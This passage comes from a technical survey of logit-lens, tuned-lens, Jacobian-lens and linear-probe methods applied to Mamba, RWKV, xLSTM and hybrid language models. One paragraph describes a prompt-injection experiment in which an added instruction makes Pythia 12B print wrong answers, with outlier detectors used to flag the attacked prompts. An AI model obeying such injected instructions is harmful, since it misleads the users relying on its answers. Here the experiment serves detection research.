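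*LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, writes the translator as $x + Wx + b$, with $W$ starting at zero. Weight decay then pulls $W$ back towards zero, and therefore the translator back towards the identity. As a result, a tuned lens that has not trained for long enough will resemble the logit lens. In the early layers of a model with tied embeddings, it will tend to return the input token.

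The exact training recipe doesn't seem to matter much. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a Pythia lens on 100 million tokens of web text with a different optimiser, Muon. The resulting layer-by-layer profiles correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the published lens.

Changing the loss is riskier. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted its translators by squared error instead of KL divergence. Larger errors in a coordinate add more to the squared error, whether or not that coordinate affects the output, so on Mamba-2 one outlier coordinate could account for much of the loss. KL divergence is computed after the normalisation and $W_U$, so only errors that change the prediction add to it.

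### The cost for Mamba-2.8B

One translator for Mamba-2.8B has 2,560² + 2,560 = 6,556,160 parameters. The model needs one for each of the vectors $x_0$ to $x_{63}$ and none for $x_{64}$, which the output step already decodes correctly. Together the translators have about 420 million parameters, or 15% of the model's parameter count. A 32-layer transformer of the same width, such as Pythia-2.8B, needs half as many translators. In 32-bit precision the Mamba translators take 1.7 GB, and the gradients and momentum bring this to about 5 GB.

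Multiplying by $W_U$ takes most of the computation. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, decoding one vector takes about 128 million multiplications, compared with 6.6 million for the translator. Decoding all 64 layers takes about 8.6 billion per token, roughly three times the model's own forward pass. This is still practical for 66 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues say their code can train a full set of translators in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Training translators for every second layer would halve the computation for Mamba and still give as many readings as for a transformer of the same size.

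Learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer would require far more parameters, about 8 billion for Mamba-2.8B. Belrose and colleagues also found that such matrices needed more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

### Checking the fit on held-out text

A tuned lens needs evaluation text that its translators never saw in training. Belrose and colleagues used 16.4 million held-out tokens per model. At each layer, the tuned lens's KL divergence from the final distribution should be about the same on this text as on the training text, and lower than the logit lens's. A translator that does worse than the logit lens has trained badly, because training starts from the logit lens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* resets a translator to the identity if it never improves on the identity in validation.

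The tuned lens can also hide a programming error that shows up in the logit lens. If the code saves a Mamba layer's mixer output instead of the full residual stream, the logit lens gives strange readings, but a translator can learn to make reasonable predictions even from the wrong vector, and the resulting curve may look normal. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes the last-layer check, which catches this error. As a second control, it requires a lens with identity translators to reproduce the logit lens. The paper follows the 2023 batch size and step count on transformers.

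The held-out text should also resemble the inputs under study. *LatentLens* applied tuned lenses to image patches that a language model receives as tokens. For one pairing of a language model with an image encoder, the translators made early layers more readable. But at layers 24 to 31, the share of interpretable readings was 31 to 44 percentage points lower than with the logit lens, despite the identity initialization and weight decay. A lens for Mamba trained on the Pile could fail similarly on chat transcripts or code in an unusual format.

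Moving a lens to a fine-tuned version of its model is a milder change. Belrose and colleagues moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. At worst, the transferred lens's divergence from the final output was 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. Whether Mamba lenses transfer this well to fine-tuned models is unknown.

### Tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV-4

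Paulo and colleagues followed the 2023 recipe as closely as they could. They trained lenses for Mamba 790M, 1.4B and 2.8B and for RWKV-4 3B on a slice of the Pile's validation text, and used Pythia as the matched transformer. They list only the 3B version of RWKV-4 in the main text, but the appendix has curves for several sizes. All these models were trained on the Pile, so neither the training data nor the lens data favours one architecture.

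The main findings on transformers also held for recurrent models. At every layer, the tuned lens had a clearly lower loss than the logit lens, and the loss fell steadily with depth. These results are the best evidence so far that recurrent language models refine a next-token prediction layer by layer. They also show that many of the logit lens's poor readings in these models come from a coordinate mismatch that an affine map can correct.

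Prediction error doesn't always fall steadily from layer to layer, even in transformers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested six transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. Ordinary tuned lenses, trained only on the model's output, came closer to the true probabilities at early-to-middle layers than the model's final output did, perhaps because patterns learned in pretraining dominate the later layers. Paulo and colleagues' result covers text like the training data, and a recurrent model might also behave differently on artificial sequences.

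At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens had a higher loss than those of Pythia and RWKV-4 at the same fraction of depth. This was the only clear difference between the architectures.

### What a comparison by fraction of depth hides

Dividing the layer number by the total adjusts for Mamba having more layers, but two models can have done different kinds of computation at the same fraction. Halfway through, Mamba-2.8B has run 32 mixers, each of which can bring in information from earlier tokens. Pythia-2.8B has run 16 attention modules and 16 MLPs, and the MLPs process each position separately. The fraction also gives every layer equal weight, although deleting the first layer of a Pythia model does far more damage than deleting any other.

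The curves also end at different heights, because at full depth each lens gives the model's own loss. Part of any gap between two curves may therefore reflect how well the models predict text overall, not how early they form their predictions. Plotting the KL divergence from each model's final distribution would remove this difference, since every curve would end at zero. It would probably also widen the gap between Mamba and Pythia, because Mamba models tend to predict text at least as well as Pythia models of the same size. Mamba's loss must then fall faster in the later layers to make up for its slow start.

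### From the input token to the next token in Mamba-130M

A prediction trajectory is easiest to read as a grid, with a column for each token position, a row for each layer and the top token in each cell. Reading a column from the first layer to the last shows how the prediction at that position changes. In Pythia 12B, for example, the lens's predictions after the words "It was the best of times" become very confident at early layers, which Belrose and colleagues take as a sign that the model has partly memorised the passage.

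Paulo and colleagues show a grid of lens predictions for Mamba-130M, the smallest Mamba, on a text that consists mostly of the phrases "like this" and "like that". In the early layers, the lens returns the input token, so at the position of "like" it returns "like". In the later layers, it returns the token that comes next. The layers in between replace the input token with the next one, much as the first update in the three-word example had to cancel "cat" while adding "sat".

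The early readings are surprising for a tuned lens because they still echo the input token. Training pushes the translator to match the final distribution, which rarely ranks the input token first, so it should remove the echo. The remaining echo suggests either that training ended too soon or that an affine map can't do much better at those layers.

The example is also too narrow to show how Mamba predicts in general. The text has so few distinct words that the current token is often a reasonable guess for the token one or two positions later, and a model can predict much of the text by copying what followed the same word before. A passage without repetition would show more clearly at which layer the lens stops returning the input token. A useful summary would compare the input token's rank at each layer with that of the model's final choice, averaged over many positions.

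### Do tied embeddings explain Mamba's higher loss?

Paulo and colleagues suggest that tied embeddings explain Mamba's higher loss with the tuned lens as well. RWKV-4 is also recurrent, but its embeddings are untied and its lens doesn't share Mamba's disadvantage, so a fixed-size state can't be the whole explanation. The size of the translators can't fully explain the higher loss either, at least at 2.8 billion parameters, where Mamba and Pythia have the same width.

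The hypothesis fits the logit lens better than the tuned lens. A translator can map the input token's direction to that of a likely next token, as the quarter turn did, so tying doesn't force the lens to predict the input token. Tying could still raise the loss in two ways.

The first possible cause is incomplete training. A tied model's translators start from a map that strongly predicts the wrong token, and weight decay pulls them back towards that map. If this is the cause, training for more steps with less weight decay should shrink the gap. The published Mamba models are enough to test this.

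The second is that a translator can't improve the embeddings themselves. At $x_0$ no layer has run and the lens sees only the current token, so the best it can do is a table of which tokens tend to follow which. In a tied model with embedding matrix $E$, one row per token, and leaving out normalisation and the constant, that table has the form

$$E A_0^{\top} E^{\top}$$

An untied model has separate input and output embedding matrices. It can give two tokens similar input vectors because similar words follow them, and different output vectors because different words precede them. A tied model uses the same vector for both roles, which forces a compromise that no choice of $A_0$ can remove. The OLMo-1B comparison by Lopardo and colleagues supports this, since the trained lens did worse at the input layer of the tied transformer than at that of the untied one.

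That comparison shows that tying can make a trained lens worse at the input. It doesn't show that the effect lasts into the middle of the network, where Mamba's loss is also higher, or that it is as large in Mamba. Settling this would require training four models on the same text: a transformer and a Mamba, each with tied and with separate embeddings. If tying is responsible, the tied transformer's curve should rise towards Mamba's, and the untied Mamba's should fall towards Pythia's. If the architecture is responsible, both Mambas should stay above both transformers. Training models of about 130 million parameters would take little enough compute to be practical, but separate embeddings add nearly 40 million parameters at that size, so the untied models would need smaller layers to keep the totals equal.

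Existing tied transformers are a poor substitute because the ones Belrose and colleagues trained lenses on (GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM) learned from different data than Mamba did. A quicker check is to find the layer where the gap between Mamba and Pythia first appears. No mixer has run at $x_0$, so a gap there suggests that the embeddings are the cause. If the gap is small at $x_0$ and grows over the next layers, Mamba's blocks are the more likely cause. Mamba, which has no separate MLPs, may form its predictions in later layers.

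On present evidence, tying probably explains part of the early gap. Its share of the gap in the middle layers is an open question.

### The 2023 tests that recurrent models still lack

Paulo and colleagues trained lenses and plotted loss by layer, as in the 2023 paper, but did not repeat its other experiments. In one of these, a causal experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased the directions that most influenced the lens's predictions and found that they also tended to influence the model's output. Wang and Reid have run causal experiments on Mamba models, but they used directions from another kind of lens.

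A second experiment tested whether prediction trajectories can reveal prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tells the model to ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer, fitted standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts, and tested whether the detectors flagged the attacked prompts.

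One tuned-lens detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five tasks, including BoolQ, where the attack cut accuracy from 67% to zero, but only 0.73 on ARC-Easy and 0.64 on SciQ. A simpler method, which measures how far a middle-layer vector lies from normal ones, also scored 1.00 on those five tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks. Any attempt on Mamba should include this simpler method, which needs no translators. Paulo and colleagues built an anomaly detector for Mamba, but it used the outputs of linear probes.

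The third experiment used "prediction depth", the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. Pythia 12B tended to learn examples with a greater prediction depth later in training, and this relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. Repeating the experiment requires a lens and checkpoints saved throughout training. Comparing Mamba with transformers would again require expressing its prediction depth as a fraction of its layers.

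### Steps that a trained lens can skip

A trained lens often gives the answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. It also showed the model starting to turn "best" into "worst" six layers earlier.

Such a shift may mean that the model had already formed the answer at the earlier layer, in different coordinates from the final layer's, or that the translator computed part of the answer itself. Suppose a vector contains one direction for "France" and another for "the question asks for a capital". A translator could map the first to French words and the second to capital cities, and "Paris" would get the highest combined score before the model had retrieved the capital. The loss rewards this mapping because "Paris" will be the model's final prediction.

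Barez and colleagues write that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does, and cite Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. That paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which also applies a matrix to $x_l$ before decoding but doesn't train it to match the output. The matrix is the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to $x_l$, averaged over many prompts and over the current and later positions. It shows how a small change at layer $l$ would, on average, change what the model goes on to write.

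Wang and Reid compared the three lenses on Mamba-2 2.7B and Pythia-2.8B. Their prompts require an intermediate concept that is not the answer, such as Seattle in a question about the state where the Space Needle stands. For each prompt, they took the concept's best rank across all layers. A score of 1 means the concept ranked first at some layer for every prompt, and a score of 0 means it never entered the top 100. The scores below are for the residual stream.

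| Task | Mamba-2: logit | Mamba-2: tuned | Mamba-2: Jacobian | Pythia: logit | Pythia: tuned | Pythia: Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.296 | 0.353 | 0.470 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.583 | 0.674 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
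| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.287 | 0.239 | 0.377 |

These scores don't show the tuned lens skipping more than the logit lens. The tuned lens recovers the concept better on five of the six tasks in Pythia and on three in Mamba-2, where most of the differences are small. But the score uses only the best layer, so a tuned lens could show the concept at fewer layers than the logit lens and still score well. The columns for the two models also aren't directly comparable, because a concept has 63 layers to appear in for Mamba-2 and only 31 for Pythia.

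Comparing the lenses within each model is more informative. On Pythia, the Jacobian lens beats the other two on every task. On Mamba-2, it beats the tuned lens on three tasks and loses to it on three, so the best lens for a transformer isn't necessarily the best for a recurrent model's residual stream.

Wang and Reid found that the derivatives in Mamba-2's early layers vary greatly with context. Between different prompts, their average cosine similarity was 0.03 at layer 0 and 0.54 at layer 56. An average of such different matrices may describe none of them well. Wang and Reid did not measure this on Pythia, so it is only a possible reason for the difference. For now, it is sensible to run both the logit lens and the tuned lens on Mamba, and to treat an intermediate step that only one of them shows as unconfirmed.

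## Adapting the lenses to RWKV, xLSTM and hybrid models

RWKV, xLSTM and the hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention all have the pre-normalised residual stream that the lenses need, so the methods carry over. Mistakes come from details specific to a checkpoint (a released set of trained weights) and to the code that runs it.

### What to check before decoding a checkpoint

| Property | Logit lens | Translator | Linear probe |
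|---|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings | Early layers tend to return the input token | Training starts from that reading | No direct effect |
| Final normalisation | Apply it once, with its weights and any bias | Same | Not used |
| Residual additions per layer | One possible reading after each addition | One translator per reading | One probe per reading |
| Rescaled activations | Almost no effect | The constant $b_l$ gets the wrong weight | The threshold shifts, AUROC doesn't |
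| Capped logits | Probabilities change, ranks don't | Include the cap in training and in use | Not used |

For Mamba and two other released models, the answers are:

| Property | Mamba | RWKV-4 | xLSTM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings | Yes | No | No |
| Normalisation before $W_U$ | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Additions per layer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescaled activations | No | In some half-precision code | No |
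| Capped logits | No | No | Yes |

Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling, and it usually adds a learned bias at the end. A checkpoint's configuration file normally records whether the embeddings are tied and whether there is a cap. The number of additions and any rescaling may be visible only in the code, and both can differ between two implementations of the same model.

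The last-layer check catches a missing cap or a wrong normalisation, but not a mistake that affects only earlier vectors. A second check adds all the saved updates to $x_0$ and compares the sum with the final vector. If they differ, the code has rescaled the stream somewhere, or $x_0$ is the wrong vector.

### Halved activations in RWKV

Half-precision numbers can't go much above 65,000, and the residual stream of a deep model can grow towards that limit. Some RWKV inference code therefore halves the stream at intervals, typically every six layers. It also divides the weights that produce later updates by the same factor, so each update keeps its size relative to the stream. Every layer normalises its input, so the model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding.

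Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gives the general form of this argument. For any choice of positive scale factors, one per layer, there is a network that computes the same function with its residual stream multiplied by those factors. The final normalisation removes the factor before decoding. For RMSNorm, leaving out the learned weights,

$$\text{Norm}(c\,x) = \frac{c\,x}{\sqrt{c^2\,\overline{x^2}+\varepsilon}} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\overline{x^2}+\varepsilon/c^2}}$$

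where $c$ is the factor, $\overline{x^2}$ is the mean of the squared entries, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. The factor survives only in the term with $\varepsilon$. In a 32-layer model, halving every six layers gives five halvings, so $c$ ends at 1/32. If the unhalved stream has a mean square of 1, the normalised vector shrinks by about 0.5%. Streams large enough to need halving shrink by less. LayerNorm behaves in the same way.

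A translator doesn't have this protection, because it acts before the normalisation. It computes $A_l(c\,x_l) + b_l$, and $b_l$ does not shrink with the stream. After five halvings, $b_l$ is 32 times as large relative to the stream as it was in training, and the readings drift towards the same few tokens in every context. Either dividing the saved vector by $c$ or training the translators on the halved activations fixes this.

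For a linear probe, multiplying every vector at a layer by $c > 0$ changes the score from $w \cdot x + b$ to $c\,(w \cdot x) + b$. The order of the examples and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set on full-precision vectors is no longer correct. A new probe trained on halved vectors can mostly compensate by learning larger weights, though a penalty on large weights then has a stronger effect.

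Rescaling also affects statistics computed from a lens's matrix. Mazaheri points out that the Jacobian lens's matrix changes size with the stream, so differences in its norm across layers can reflect an arbitrary choice of scale instead of a property of the model.

### RWKV's other departures

An RWKV layer adds to the stream twice:

$$x'_l = x_l + \text{TimeMix}(\text{Norm}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \text{ChannelMix}(\text{Norm}(x'_l))$$

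Both $x'_l$ and $x_{l+1}$ are valid inputs to a lens, and reading both shows how much each half of the layer contributes. A tuned lens needs a separate translator for each. A 32-layer RWKV model makes 64 additions to the residual stream, the same number as a 64-layer Mamba, so counting additions is a reasonable alternative to using the layer number when comparing the two models.

Unlike a transformer's MLP, channel mixing also uses the token shift, so a change from $x'_l$ to $x_{l+1}$ can include information from the previous position.

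RWKV also normalises the embedding before the first layer uses it. Some code does this inside the first block, so a hook on that block's input saves the raw embedding instead of the normalised one, which is the correct $x_0$. Adding the layers' updates to the raw embedding doesn't give the final vector, and a logit-lens reading of it is wrong because the extra normalisation has learned weights. A translator fitted to the raw embedding may hide the mistake by learning to correct for it. Readings from $x_1$ onwards are unaffected.

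RWKV-7 adds a second route between layers. Each later layer mixes its own value vector with the one that the first layer computed for the same token:

$$\tilde v_l = (1-g_l)\,v_l + g_l\,v_0$$

The gate $g_l$ lies between 0 and 1 in each channel and depends on the token. The layer still adds its update to the residual stream, so the formulas for the lenses and probes don't change. However, if a probe can't find some property of the current token in $x_l$, that doesn't show that layer $l$ lacks access to it, because the layer may still receive it through $v_0$. An experiment that replaces $x_l$ with a vector from another prompt leaves the original $v_0$ in place, so the later layers work with a mixture of information from the two prompts.

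Paulo and colleagues' published lens curves are for RWKV-4, which has no such value reuse. Apparently no one has tested whether the extra route changes a prediction trajectory. The residual stream may drop token information earlier in RWKV-7, since later layers can get it through that route.

### What is known about xLSTM

xLSTM has two kinds of block, mLSTM and sLSTM. The sLSTM block stores one number per memory cell and feeds its previous output back into its gates, which makes its recurrence nonlinear, like that of older recurrent networks. Both blocks add their outputs to a pre-normalised residual stream, so a lens can be applied to them in the same way.

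xLSTM-7B uses only mLSTM blocks. It has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 wide, and each layer adds the output of an mLSTM cell and then that of a feed-forward module. A full set of translators, one per layer, would have about 537 million parameters, or 8% of the model's own count.

Its main complication for a lens is a soft cap on the logits. The model replaces each logit $z$ with

$$30\,\tanh(z/30)$$

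which leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps every logit between −30 and 30. The function always rises, so the order of the tokens is the same with or without it. The probabilities can differ greatly. Uncapped logits of 30 and 20 make the first token about 22,000 times as likely as the second, while after the cap they become 22.8 and 17.5, and the ratio falls to about 210. A logit lens without the cap will therefore overstate confidence. Since the tuned lens learns to match the model's capped output, its own output needs the same cap during training. (xLSTM-7B also caps the inputs to its gates, but that happens inside the mixer and makes no difference to the lens.)

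No logit-lens or tuned-lens study of xLSTM seems to exist, although a small one would be easy to miss. The architecture gives a reason to expect readable later layers, and separate input and output embeddings remove one reason for early layers to return the input token. But the architecture alone doesn't show whether the lens loss falls steadily with depth or how much the tuned lens's translators help. xLSTM-7B was also trained on different text from Pythia, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the architecture.

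Grantner, Sallinger and Flechl (2026), in *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models*, tested a way of processing long inputs on Mamba-2, RWKV and xLSTM. Their code runs each block of tokens through all the layers before starting the next, and carries over one recurrent state per layer, so memory use stops growing once the text is longer than a block. The same schedule would suit a lens, which decodes each position separately and can discard a block's vectors once it has recorded the readings.

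### One residual stream in a hybrid

Most hybrids alternate recurrent and full-attention layers, and both kinds add to the same residual stream. The same logit lens therefore applies to every layer, and a tuned lens needs one translator per layer, whether that layer is recurrent or attention. Paulo and colleagues left hybrids out of their study because their definition of a recurrent network excludes attention.

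Hybrid models vary widely in layout. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a design in which about 8% of the layers are attention layers and the rest alternate between Mamba-2 and feed-forward layers. *CRANE* (2026), a paper on editing the weights of coding models, reports 12 full-attention layers in Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next's successor, Qwen3.6-27B, has the same proportion of full-attention layers. Attention layers are sparser in Granite-4.0-H-Micro, according to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

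| Model | Layers | Full attention | Recurrent | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 52 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 40 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 48 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 16 | 48 | 0 |

The meaning of "layer" varies between rows. A Nemotron-H layer adds one output to the residual stream, from either a mixer or a feed-forward module, while a Qwen layer adds two. Performance also doesn't predict the ratio of attention to recurrent layers, since *Jamba* (2024) reports no substantial difference between one attention layer per three Mamba layers and one per seven.

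To compare attention and recurrent layers, one can decode the residual stream immediately before and after each mixer and record the change in the right answer's log-probability. In a Qwen model, the second reading has to come before the feed-forward module, or the measured change will include that module's effect. Depth can also confound the comparison. Attention layers usually sit at fixed intervals, so each is best compared with its recurrent neighbours instead of with the average recurrent layer.

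Falcon-H1 runs attention and a recurrent mixer side by side and sums their outputs, so the residual stream has no point between them. One can add each output to the stream separately and decode the result, but the two changes in the prediction needn't sum to the change from adding both outputs, because the normalisation and the softmax aren't linear.

### Readings that compare attention and recurrent layers

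There seems to be no published logit-lens or tuned-lens comparison of this kind. Wang and Reid did something similar with Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, but they did not separate its layers by type. The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens on only one of six task families in Nemotron-3.5, compared with all six in Pythia-2.8B. The two models differ in size, training and feed-forward design, so the difference in results may be unrelated to attention. Still, the result suggests trying the plain logit lens first on a hybrid.

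Mazaheri's Jacobian-lens experiments on Qwen3.6-27B do distinguish between layers. In the main task, the model reads a passage, identifies its language, and looks up that language's symbol in a table in the prompt. Mazaheri replaced vectors at the final position with those from a passage in another language, then decoded the stream a few layers higher to see whether the new language's name had risen in rank.

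The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, around layer 39, which uses full attention. Replacing the stream there had at least 17 times the effect of replacing it anywhere below those middle layers, and replacing only the attention output reproduced 85% of layer 39's effect. Layers 15 and 27 also use full attention, but replacing their outputs had no significant effect. Layer 48, which is recurrent, had about a twenty-fifth of layer 39's effect on the language task but a comparable effect on a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places. So whether a layer brings in the variable depends on its depth and the task as well as the type of mixer. The active region fell at the same fraction of depth in a 62-layer transformer.

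The choice of score changed where these profiles peaked. Mazaheri first used the concept's percentile in the vocabulary, which differs by only 0.0001 between rank 1 and rank 25. The concept was most visible at layer 26 by that measure, but at layer 41 by the logarithm of its rank. Log rank or log-probability is safer for locating a layer in a hybrid.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that attention layers play a special role, using probes and transplanted vectors instead of a vocabulary lens. Its prompts require two steps, such as finding the ball from "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden". A linear probe on the residual stream at the last position had to pick out the intermediate item, here Alice, from three candidates. In all five sequential hybrids, the probe's accuracy rose most across an attention layer. Kale and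 colleagues put the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 40,000, or one in 3,000 if two Nemotron-H checkpoints with the same layout count as one.

They then copied the stream at each layer into a different story and measured how strongly the remaining layers produced the original story's answer. Unlike the logit lens, this method keeps the later layers running, so it doesn't depend on whether an intermediate vector fits $W_U$. In Nemotron-H, 95% of the rise in the answer's strength came at attention layers, although these are only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens. The share fell to 86% on a version with ordinary words. In each sequential hybrid, the rise was spread over the equivalent of about two attention layers, compared with three to eight in models that have attention everywhere. A hybrid's prediction trajectory on prompts like these should therefore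 move in one or two large steps, which would be easy to test with a logit lens.

The prompts favour attention, however, because they depend on looking up a stated fact. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) disabled components of RecurrentGemma and Jamba and located retrieval entirely in the attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found the same split for exact retrieval in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, but the reverse for the language of the answer. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy in choosing the output language when they had only the recurrent state from the prompt, and 1% when they had only the attention cache. A fair comparison of layer types needs prompts that test retrieval, prompts that test the choice of output language, and ordinary text.

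Bandarkar and colleagues found abrupt changes around attention layers in a test that involved no retrieval. They fed four hybrids the same sentences in English and 13 other languages and measured how similar the vectors were across languages at each layer. The similarity changed smoothly with depth in the non-hybrid counterparts but unevenly in the hybrids, with the sharpest change around the first full-attention layer. Their measure compares vectors within a layer, so it can't show whether the coordinates shift between layers, which is what a translator corrects. Still, the result is a reason not to save computation on a hybrid by fitting translators only at regular intervals. Placing one on each side of every attention layer would cover the points where the lens's reading is most likely to change.

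## Choosing the layer and token position for a probe

The logit lens can be applied at every layer and position without any training. A linear probe is trained on one kind of vector, so a researcher must choose which layer and token to read. A poor choice of either can make a probe fail when another choice would have worked, and recurrent models complicate the choice of token.

### The layer sweep

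The standard procedure is to try every layer:

1. Freeze the model and divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Keep all variants of one item, such as the same question with its documents reordered, in the same set.
2. Run the model once and save the residual stream at the chosen token for every layer, from $x_0$ to $x_L$.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training set.
4. Choose the layer with the best validation score.
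5. Score that layer's probe on the test set, once, and report the result.

The separate test set matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose the probes on all 64 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher scores each one on 200 examples. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with about 7 points for a model with 32 layers. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it still inflates Mamba's best score slightly more than that of a transformer with half as many layers.

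Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance on the training set before fitting also helps, because a penalty on large weights otherwise affects the coordinates unequally. This is a particular concern in Mamba-2, which has one dominant coordinate.

The probe on $x_0$ is a useful control because $x_0$ is computed before any mixer runs and so depends only on the current token. If every prompt ends with the same word, $x_0$ is identical for all of them and the probe must score at chance. A higher score means the labels have leaked in some other way.

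A recurrent model may write padding tokens into its state unless the code prevents it, whereas an attention mask hides them from a transformer. Putting the padding after the text and probing the last real token avoids the problem, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones.

Results on a transformer can suggest which layer of a recurrent model to probe first. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into a large set of features, few of which are active on any given token. The correlation between a Pythia feature and its most correlated Mamba feature averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. So a probe that works halfway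 through a transformer is worth trying first halfway through Mamba.

### Locating the answer in a long prompt

Hoang, Do and colleagues ran layer sweeps on long prompts in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025). The first version covers five models trained on the Pile, and a 2026 revision extends the comparison to 21 models.

The experiments used two tasks. In document question answering, the prompt contains several documents, one of which has the answer, followed by a question. In key-value retrieval, the prompt contains key-value pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, followed by one of the keys. The probe reads the vector at the prompt's last token and predicts the position of the right document or pair. In the revision, the right document can be in seven positions among 13 documents, so guessing gives 14.3% accuracy. The right pair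 can be in 11 positions among 35 pairs, so guessing gives 9.1%.

The first version gives these accuracies, in percent, for probes on the last layer:

| Model | Documents: 300 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | Key-value: 300 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.5 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 79.9 | 85.5 | 62.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 97.5 | 57.4 | 47.4 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 97.5 | 44.1 | 27.7 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 55.0 |
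| Mamba-2 2.7B | 97.7 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 52.2 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 89.1 | 29.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 36.9 |

Hoang and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over the two tasks, falls from 95.9% at 300 tokens to 60.9% at 2,000 tokens for Pythia-2.8B, from 93.0% to 41.7% for Mamba-2.8B, and from 86.0% to 38.2% for Mamba-2 2.7B. However, the separate task results at 2,000 tokens average 69.0% for Pythia and 41.4% for Mamba-2.8B. The Mamba-2 averages are correct. With the corrected figures, Pythia's lead over Mamba-2.8B is about 28 points instead of 19.

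Hoang and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines steadily as the context grows, and attribute this to limited capacity. On key-value retrieval, however, both transformers do slightly better at 1,000 tokens than at 300, and Mamba-2.8B does better at 4,000 tokens (58.7%) than at 2,000 (55.0%). The prompts also differ in how many documents they contain. Only a few fit in 300 tokens, so the probe probably has fewer positions to choose from, which makes its task easier.

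The comparison also does not isolate the effect of a fixed-size state. On key-value retrieval at 2,000 tokens, the two transformers are 28 points apart, while GPT-Neo is only 8 points ahead of Mamba-2.8B. Mamba-2 2.7B scores 15 points higher than Mamba-2 130M on the same prompts. Such large differences within a family show that the scores depend heavily on how well each model does the task. One could separate the two effects by comparing models with the same task accuracy, or by comparing probe accuracy only on prompts that both models answer correctly.

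Using a pair's position in the list as the probe's target may also favour transformers. GPT-Neo adds a position vector to every token's embedding, so whatever attention copies from a pair can include its position. A recurrent model adds all the pairs into one state array without a position vector. Because a model can return the right value without recording its position, a probe for the document's topic, or for the first character of the value, would test more directly whether the needed content has reached the last token.

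### The drop from the best layer to the last

For most of these models, an intermediate layer gives a better probe than the last one. In the text, Hoang and colleagues put the difference at 13.9 points for Mamba-2 2.7B and 10.5 for Mamba-2.8B. Those figures are correct for document question answering at 1,000 tokens, but the drops on key-value retrieval are much larger. At 2,000 tokens they are:

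| Model | Best layer | Last layer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 89.1% | 62.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.9% | 90.5% | 9.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 81.5% | 55.0% | 26.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 88.6% | 52.2% | 36.4 |

A probe at Mamba-2 2.7B's best layer is almost as accurate as one on GPT-Neo. At a layer before the last, Mamba-2's last token encodes the position of almost nine in ten pairs, but a researcher who probed only the last layer would conclude that the model had lost the position of nearly half the pairs. Most of Mamba-2's deficit on this task therefore can't be due to the state forgetting the pairs.

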